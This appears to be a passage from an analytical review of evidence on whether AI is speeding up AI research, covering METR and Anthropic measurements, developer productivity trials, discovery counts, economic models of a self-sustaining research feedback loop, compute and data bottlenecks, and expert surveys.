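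A more direct measure is the share of research that Claude leads. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and these ratings might overstate or understate Claude's role. The share can also rise without saving people time. If agents make some kinds of experiment so easy that researchers run ten times as many, Claude's share grows even though people do as much work as before. If Claude instead took over 26 percent of the existing work and needed no human time to do it, people would have about 35 percent more time for the rest.

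Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is automated optimization of a learning system, and the improvement between models is large. But the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. Google's kernel was part of a production system, where a 23 percent gain was notable.

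The highest estimates come from staff. Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its employees about 4 times as productive, and informal self-reports cited by Cotra put the figure for newer internal models at about 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but having each technical employee get four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls a speed-up of this kind very unlikely. An employee who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time could honestly report a factor of 4 and still fall far short of that definition.

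Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with benchmark estimates of the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is expected because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if the internal horizons grew at the same rate as the benchmark ones, they would reach the same length about five doublings later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, which suggests that progress on well-specified tasks may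 not carry over fully to research.

### Trials of developer productivity

The best evidence for distrusting staff estimates is a randomized trial METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

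The trial used tools from early 2025, so we can learn little from it about how much today's agents help. It is still strong evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI helps or hinders their own work. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions, as well as the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options.

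Repeating the trial with better tools has proved difficult. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of developers were withholding some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part at all. Both effects remove cases where AI probably helps most, so METR regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound. The problem would be worse at a company where nearly everyone works with agents all day, since few employees would agree to give them up for an experiment.

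Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, asking separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. The distinction is useful because someone can build three extra dashboards in a day that may be worth little. METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions.

Checking quality also lowers some of the more impressive figures. A study summarized in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Code that passes the tests can still need a good deal of human work, which a count of solved tasks leaves out.

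The productivity studies are therefore consistent with a wide range of speed-ups, including one large enough to double Anthropic's pace. Self-reports can easily overstate the speed-up, as the early trial shows, and selection effects like the later ones can easily make a trial understate it.

### Whether public discoveries have sped up

If AI is speeding up research broadly, the public record should contain more discoveries. In August 2026 METR collected every time series it could find and looked for a change in slope around the start of the year. METR used AI agents to collect and analyze the data, and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

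| Series | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Rating of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | up about 50 points a year | no change in trend |
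| Speed of Gurobi, a commercial optimization program | up 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in four yearly releases | no release yet |

The discovery of security flaws has clearly accelerated, but the counts overstate the change somewhat. Of the 15 flaws in cURL that METR could link to AI, 12 were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of known flaws grew 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had exploited grew 10 percent. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after their discovery, so growth in exploited flaws may still catch up.

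METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure because the number of papers doesn't show how many discoveries were made. It also checked older lists of open problems and found three that had been solved with the help of AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. METR considers three solutions weak evidence of acceleration.

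METR found no clear acceleration in the series on algorithms, which are the closest to AutoML. Two of these series come from contests to train a network as fast as possible. The first contest requires 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a single GPU. An automated system from the company Hiverge cut its 2.59-second record by about 23 percent, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest. The second contest is to train a small language model. METR counted five contributions by AI there, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

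METR calls this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had shown in January that a simple model could improve the best known results on five optimization problems at trivial cost. It suggests that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on other problems, that language models may be better suited to some problems, or that the data may be poor. Companies may also keep their algorithms secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models.

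Secrecy would explain why the public record is flat despite METR's later findings at Anthropic, but so could diminishing returns. Both training contests have run for years on a fixed problem, and a network that trains in about two seconds may leave little to improve. If each further saving takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a lot of work just to keep the pace from falling. The public record would look the same if AI were contributing very little.

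### A faster pace or a rising one

Quite different histories can produce the same average speed-up over one year. On METR's graph, Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 index points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier trend, which was therefore about 15 points a year. The table extends three made-up histories that all begin with a gain of 29 points.

| History | Total after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
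|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace of 15 a year | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| A steady new pace of 29 a year | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 29 | 87 | 203 |

Only the last is what a compounding process would look like. A better training method or an unusually large model could produce the first, and a fixed amount of help from AI could produce the second, at least for a while.

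The data count against a single jump, though not decisively. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old pace. The internal models that METR added don't fit that pattern, because they continue along a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) had a language model redraw the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's ratio suggests.

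There is much less evidence that the pace is still rising. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, as one would expect if the pace were rising. But the change is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a few strong models could have caused it.

Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's method could also help with the present question. Epoch fits straight lines and accelerating curves to part of the data, then checks which better predict the rest.

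Another year of data might be enough to show whether the pace has doubled again, which would bring 58 points a year, compared with the current interval of roughly 23 to 43. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could blur the result because they separate the best models less clearly. Delay could blur it too, because a model that speeds up research affects the index only after its successors have been trained, and the strongest models Anthropic's staff were using in October had hardly had time to have that effect.

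## Economic models of the feedback loop and the data they rest on

The first section left open whether research effort or research difficulty would grow faster once machines took over the work. Economists have reduced that question to a product of three numbers, which determines whether a feedback loop speeds up without extra staff or chips from outside. Rough data exist for two of the three.

### How discoveries depend on earlier discoveries

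An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. If a farm harvests 0.3 percent more wheat when it uses 1 percent more fertilizer, the elasticity of its harvest with respect to fertilizer is 0.3.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles whenever researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the training compute. With constant elasticities, the model is

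yearly gain in *A* = *L*ᵐ × *A*ⁿ

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *m* is the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to *L*. The exponent *n* measures how earlier discoveries affect new ones. Earlier discoveries can help by providing better tools or hinder by using up the easy ideas.

Suppose the staff stays the same. If *n* is 0.5, the yearly gain only doubles by the time *A* has quadrupled, so *A*'s percentage growth rate halves. If *n* is 1, the percentage rate stays constant. If *n* is above 1, the rate rises with no outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

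In ordinary industries *n* is far too low for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that found values well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress required ever more research effort. Studies of software and of AI algorithms also find *n* below 1 when they exclude help from AI.

AI adds a second path. Better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. To include this, replace the staff *L* with a total effort *R*, which combines people, AI and the compute for experiments. Let *s* be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *e* the response of research effort to capability. A 1 percent rise in *A* then raises the yearly gain by *n* percent directly and by another *m* × *e* × *s* percent through better models. Acceleration sustains itself if the two add up to more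 than 1, and rearranging that gives

*m*/(1 − *n*) × *e* × *s* > 1

The first factor is the return to research. It measures how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there.

### Putting numbers into the condition

When progress is steady, research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The return to research then equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency tripled every year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

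The estimate of *s* comes from comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. It assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute. The slope is about 6.5 points per natural-log unit, so doubling either one adds about 4.5 points.

They have almost no direct evidence on *e*, so they solve for the value that would satisfy the condition. With a return of 1, the condition is 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, which holds if *e* is above 0.154. This means one more ECI point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

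This is the tipping point because a small gain produces another of the same size each time around the loop. Suppose a company permanently adds enough staff to raise algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent in the long run. Its models gain 0.065 points, which at 15.4 percent a point adds 1 percent to research effort, and that raises efficiency by another 1 percent. With a weaker response of 9 percent a point, the first 1 percent leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32, and so on. This is the shrinking series described in the first section, and its total has a ceiling of about 2.3 percent.

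Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual response at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them 4 times as productive. A factor of 4 over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. To reach the threshold on average, productivity would have had to grow by a factor of nearly 12 over those 16 points.

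The comparison combines a survey about one model with the score of another, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes people's productivity, while *e* concerns research effort as a whole, including compute for experiments. If research effort scales with labor to the power of 0.55, as Redwood Research assumes, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point.

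### An average below the threshold

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose each of the first 12 points added 4 percent to research effort and each of the last 4 added 26 percent. Research effort still grows by a factor of 4 and the average is still 9 percent per point, but the latest points are far above the threshold. Whether progress is now accelerating by itself depends on the latest value.

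Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff surveys also suggest a rise. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median, and soon afterwards said Mythos made them 4 times as productive. A true doubling of research effort between the two models would meet the threshold if they were less than 4.5 points apart. But Todd doubts that the gains are this large, and the figures again describe only people's work.

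*e* can also be estimated from spending instead of surveys. Suppose one more ECI point raises the productivity of a group of AI researchers as much as adding *g* percent more copies of the old model would. The response of research effort is then *g* percent times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive values of *g* between 15 and 30 from an older study of the trade-off between training compute and running compute. If *g* is 30, companies would cross the threshold when they spent about half of their research budget on running AI researchers. Spending the whole budget that way would not quite be enough if *g* is 15.

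No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so that fraction must have started at 1 percent or less. The response was therefore probably tiny until recently, and it has been rising fast. The values of *g* are old, though, and they rest on the assumption that a smarter model is interchangeable with more copies of a weaker one. That assumption is doubtful for problems the weaker model can't solve.

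### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra works in the opposite direction. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, assumes AI is the cause, and asks how much faster the researchers must be working. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has used for innovations that raise algorithmic efficiency. AI speeds up only the multipliers. If they normally supply two thirds of progress, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they supply half, they must arrive 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
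2. Researchers need compute to test ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With unchanged compute, doubling output takes researchers who are 4 times as fast, and tripling it takes 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10.

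The factor of 10 means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra stresses that the factor could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

The second step matters most. Redwood Research published a similar calculation after the release of Mythos, also using two thirds for the share of algorithms, and considered several exponents for labor and compute.

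| Exponent on labor | Exponent on experimental compute | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 (Redwood's preferred value) | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's value) | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 |

Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take a speed-up of about 40x, roughly ten times what it saw with Mythos. That would imply a labor exponent of only 0.25. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this.

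All these figures assume that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster, because a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. If both inputs rise by the same factor, each needs to rise only 2.5-fold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below one half, compared with METR's guess of 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experimental compute is budgeted separately.

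Cunningham and colleagues' model provides a check on Cotra's third step. To keep algorithms improving at twice the old rate, research effort must grow at twice its old rate, which means ninefold a year instead of threefold. If staff and chips keep tripling, AI has to supply the remaining factor of 3. With Cotra's square root, the researchers' speed-up must grow ninefold a year, starting at 4, passing 10 after five months and reaching 36 after a year. If algorithms are improving at 2.5 times the old rate, the speed-up would start at about 6 and reach about 170 after a year.

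Tenfold faster researchers are therefore consistent with an AI-driven doubling that is a few months old, but hard to reconcile with one that has lasted since October 2025, unless experimental compute also grew faster. METR's account fits the first case, because it gives factors other than AI a larger role at the beginning.

Even a true tenfold speed-up would not show that the loop sustains itself. On Cotra's assumptions, it would multiply research effort by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Over 16 ECI points, that is about 7 percent per point, less than half the 15 percent threshold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each further point would have to help research considerably more than the average point has so far, or the threshold would have to be lower.

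### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threshold could well be lower, because a threefold yearly gain is only one of several estimates. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and the margins of error from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold.

Some researchers pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute of models that reach it has fallen over the years. Few models qualify, so one odd pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become 5¹², or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems, which reduces the effect of such pairs but usually assumes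 that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make an estimate as much as nine times too high.

Epoch AI's essay estimates a gain of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows how this range affects Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if research effort still triples every year. The return is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly increase in effort, so a tenfold gain from a threefold increase gives ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1.

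| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort per ECI point needed for self-sustaining acceleration, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4 |

At 10-fold, the 9 percent response would be above the threshold, so the conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration depends on an uncertain figure from 2024. The lower estimate of 5 percent, which allows for the compute that research needs, would still be below the threshold.

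Anthropic's own record does not settle which figure is right. Before the recent acceleration, its models gained about 15 index points a year. If a point means the same on Anthropic's version of the index, this corresponds to a combined tenfold yearly rise in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute across the industry had been growing 4- to 5-fold a year, which would leave a little over 2-fold for algorithms. But Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. In that case, algorithms and data would account for nearly all of the tenfold rise.

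Earlier models of a "software intelligence explosion" usually assumed that AI had taken over all research. In the simplest version, doubling algorithmic efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so *e* × *s* equals 1 and an explosion depends only on whether the return to research exceeds 1. Published estimates of the return range from below 1 to above it. Many of them used the threefold figure, so a higher rate would raise them. Epoch AI's essay nevertheless concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, because of what seems to have produced the gains.

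### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, it should have risen about a million-fold over that period, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI's essay suggests two explanations: better data, and innovations that help only in large training runs.

The main evidence for the second comes from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, at different amounts of training compute. At 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10¹⁶, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, near the frontier of the time, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of the gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model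 size and the amount of training data. The other innovations they examined contributed little.

On this account, much of the algorithmic progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions came from applying a few old ones at ever larger scale. If training compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, however many researchers worked on it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also increases. At that point *s* is zero, so no amount of help from AI can satisfy the acceleration condition on fixed hardware.

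But the study reached 10²³ by extrapolating its results across about five orders of magnitude, and it did not test improvements in later training stages. Companies also expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might find methods that suit smaller runs, as academic groups already try to do. If so, the historical pattern partly reflects what people were looking for, and *s* would fall less than the extreme formula implies.

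### Too little compute for experiments

AI companies use a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu describe the work that comes before such a run, which includes testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. They found a similar split at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

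If researchers become much faster but have no more chips, they could end up waiting for results. How serious this is depends on how easily labor can replace compute, for example by having researchers think longer before each experiment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and at 1 they combine as in Cotra's square root. The table shows the effect on research output when labor and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

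| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute is 0.5, research could never go more than twice as fast on the same chips. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies' mix of staff and compute changed with prices, but the results were inconclusive. Compute is a much tighter limit if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but it isn't clear whether they do.

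There is some reason to think that small experiments are an unreliable guide to what works at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Training models to reason at length would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. The same problem appeared on a tiny scale in Auto-Research Arena, where the winning programs lost their advantage when training lasted an hour.

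The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. TasteVal supports this directly, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with less than half their GPU time. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment at any given level of capability. METR's findings are also evidence against the tightest limits. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress and now improve 2.5 times as fast, either the elasticity is above 0.5 or, as Tadepalli suspects, Anthropic has sharply increased its experimental compute.

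A company could measure the elasticity by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive and suggest cheaper experiments, such as varying the amount of AI labor. Companies could also ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Basic accounting data would also help. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since begun to report how the company divides its compute and how much research AI performs. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which affects the threshold most, is still missing.

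### Whether progress depends on data

Better data is the other explanation for the enormous measured gains. Epoch AI's essay draws on the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

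Training on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. In the statistics, this counts as a roughly thirtyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But someone had to train BERT first, and copying it does not produce a better model. To the extent that estimates of algorithmic progress include such savings, they overstate how quickly the most capable models can improve themselves.

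If good data comes mainly from people, it could run short however much algorithms improve. Training on the same text also can't reduce a model's loss below the irreducible loss of that text. Filtering web pages seems to bring a one-time gain, because the same junk can only be removed once.

Data for later training stages may be easier to expand. A common form is the reinforcement-learning environment, a set of automatically checked tasks on which a model practises. AI systems can help build these environments, and more capable systems should build better ones. Data would then be part of the feedback loop instead of an outside limit on it. An Epoch AI author raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive an explosion, but does not know how far this could go. Progress of this kind would also need less growth in training compute than the gains Gundlach and colleagues studied.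 Like the evaluators in earlier sections, this approach works best where a program can check the answer.

### Human judgement and the supply of easy ideas

People can become the bottleneck if AI takes over most of research but not all of it. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take 90 percent of a project's time, and people need as long as before for the rest, such as deciding which results to believe. The project then goes ten times as fast, and improving the automated part further can't speed it up. If AI does 99 percent, the project can go at most 100 times as fast.

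The part of AI research that still needs human judgement is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's choices about the next step in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This suggests that "research taste" improves along with other skills, though the models are still far from never needing a person's judgement.

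It is harder to determine what a company gains by buying more AI labor. In July 2026, METR researchers measured this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. An agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people could still make progress by spending more.

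Cunningham compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, and extra hours don't make it taller. On this view, running more copies of a model adds little, while a better model can find improvements that the old one couldn't. This would make the response to capability, *e*, larger than the spending calculation suggests, but the gains would come in bursts after each new model. The agent's curve comes from a single run on one heavily optimized problem, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is better evidence that an agent's gains level off than of where the limit is today.

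### Growth spurts

The factors in the acceleration condition can change over time, so progress can sustain its own acceleration for a while and then stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a growth spurt, and expect spurts because AI is much better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Some parts have little room for improvement. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, the best possible kernel is only twice as fast. And if that kernel takes up 5 percent of a training run's time, as Google's seems to have done, a perfect version would shorten the run by 2.5 percent.

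Even if AI can keep improving one part of a process without limit, the overall gains can still shrink. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half in a part that AI can improve and half in a part that it can't. Each time AI doubles the efficiency of the first part, the total falls, to 75 units, then 62.5, then 56.3. Overall efficiency rises by 33 percent, then 20, then 11, and it can never more than double unless AI can improve the second part too.

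This suggests that AI will help most where checking a result takes little compute, as with kernels, and least with new architectures, which may prove their worth only in a large training run. Progress might therefore come in spurts, with pauses between them. A few excellent quarters could be the start of a lasting acceleration or part of a temporary spurt.

The same unevenness could let AI improve faster at AI research than at other work, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that these "narrow" capabilities could accelerate while the "broad" ones that the wider economy values do not, for example because broad skills depend on scarce data. AI could then make astonishing progress in mathematics, programming and chip design but remain mediocre at messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration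 in all capabilities, although a narrow system might also discover something of general use, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Burtsev derives a closely related condition in a different way and also accounts for delay. Burtsev's "reproduction number" compares how much each gain in research ability adds to later research with how quickly the problems get harder. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But each improvement has to be built into a new model, which must be trained and tested before it can help develop the next one. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 a year, however many researchers and chips the company has. Faster growth requires shorter cycles or a larger reproduction number.

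In Burtsev's model, extra money and staff speed up progress but don't change whether progress amplifies itself. A company can therefore improve very fast while below the threshold for self-amplification, or pass that threshold without any sign of it yet in its benchmark scores.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and products. Each company's gains would die out if it worked alone, but together they reach 1.1, and the gains grow. An estimate based on a single company could leave out this effect entirely. Secrecy, which companies often adopt for commercial reasons, would weaken it.

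### The loop through revenue and chips

So far, chips have counted as an outside input. But better models earn more money, and companies spend much of it on chips, which allow larger training runs and more experiments. A 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues gives the general theory of such economic loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to extend their condition.

Progress now sustains its own acceleration if three contributions add up to more than 1:

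- The first is the product from before, in which better algorithms lead to better models and then to better algorithms. With the 9 percent response, it is about 0.56.
- The second runs from better models to more revenue, more training compute and data, and better models again. It needs no algorithmic progress at all.
- The third runs from better algorithms through better models and revenue to more compute for research, which leads to better algorithms again.

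If we ignore data and the third contribution, the second has to supply the missing 0.44. Since *s* is also 6.5 for training compute, it does so if each ECI point adds about 7 percent to what a company can spend. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which works out to 7 percent a point if the models gained 15 points a year over the same period. On these crude numbers, the economic loop is just large enough to push the system over the threshold.

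The calculation attributes all revenue growth to better models. Some of it surely came from customers slowly adopting existing models, and that adoption could continue for years without any new model. Companies have also paid for chips mostly with investors' money, so their spending follows expectations more than sales. Investors can speed up the loop by paying in advance, or stop it by losing confidence. Building chips and data centers also takes much longer than improving software.

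An AI company's computing capacity can grow faster than chip production only for a limited time. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers still have less than half of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than total supply by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much of the supply that they can grow only as fast as chip production. World AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so sustaining that growth for long would require AI to enlarge the whole economy.

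There is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it stopped at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

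## Expert surveys, forecasts and the reasons experts give

The economic models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much each better AI model adds to research. Experts can offer judgements instead, and some have seen company data that outsiders have not. But the surveys with direct questions about acceleration were done before METR's measurements at Anthropic, and their questions cover quite different events.

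### Surveys from before 2026

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely a modern version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Slightly more than half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance.

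That is a lot of support for a dramatic claim, but the wording makes it easy to agree with. The claim covers what *could* happen once AI does nearly all research and sets no date for that, so someone who expects AI to reach that point in 2090 can give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2027.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) also asked for reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

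This share is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through professional contacts or the recommendations of earlier participants. Most of the others had written about the subject or taken part in related workshops. Such people know the arguments well, but they are also more likely than their colleagues to think the subject important.

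The disagreements among them are more informative. In a follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 who addressed the point expected current trends in scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Of the full 25, 16 expressed doubt at some stage about positive feedback, the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. At least three people must have held both views, which are consistent because AI could do a researcher's job without making each advance easier than the last.

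Experts who doubted that such self-improvement would happen soon most often said that AI needs a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or taste. Developers can't easily train a model to have paradigm-shifting ideas, because even veteran researchers cannot reliably recognize such ideas in advance. TasteVal is a poor test of this claim because neither the models nor the human experts came up with new components in it.

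Company researchers were more inclined than academics to expect explosive growth. Interviewees offered Field three explanations: believers go to work at the companies, company staff see progress first-hand, and companies have reason to exaggerate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an expert meeting, suggests another explanation, that academics became averse to speculation after the "AI winters", when overpromising had damaged the field's reputation. The account adds that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident will stay out of reach for long.

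If company staff are more confident because they have seen more, outsiders should move towards their view. But if people who were already confident choose to work there, their confidence adds little evidence.

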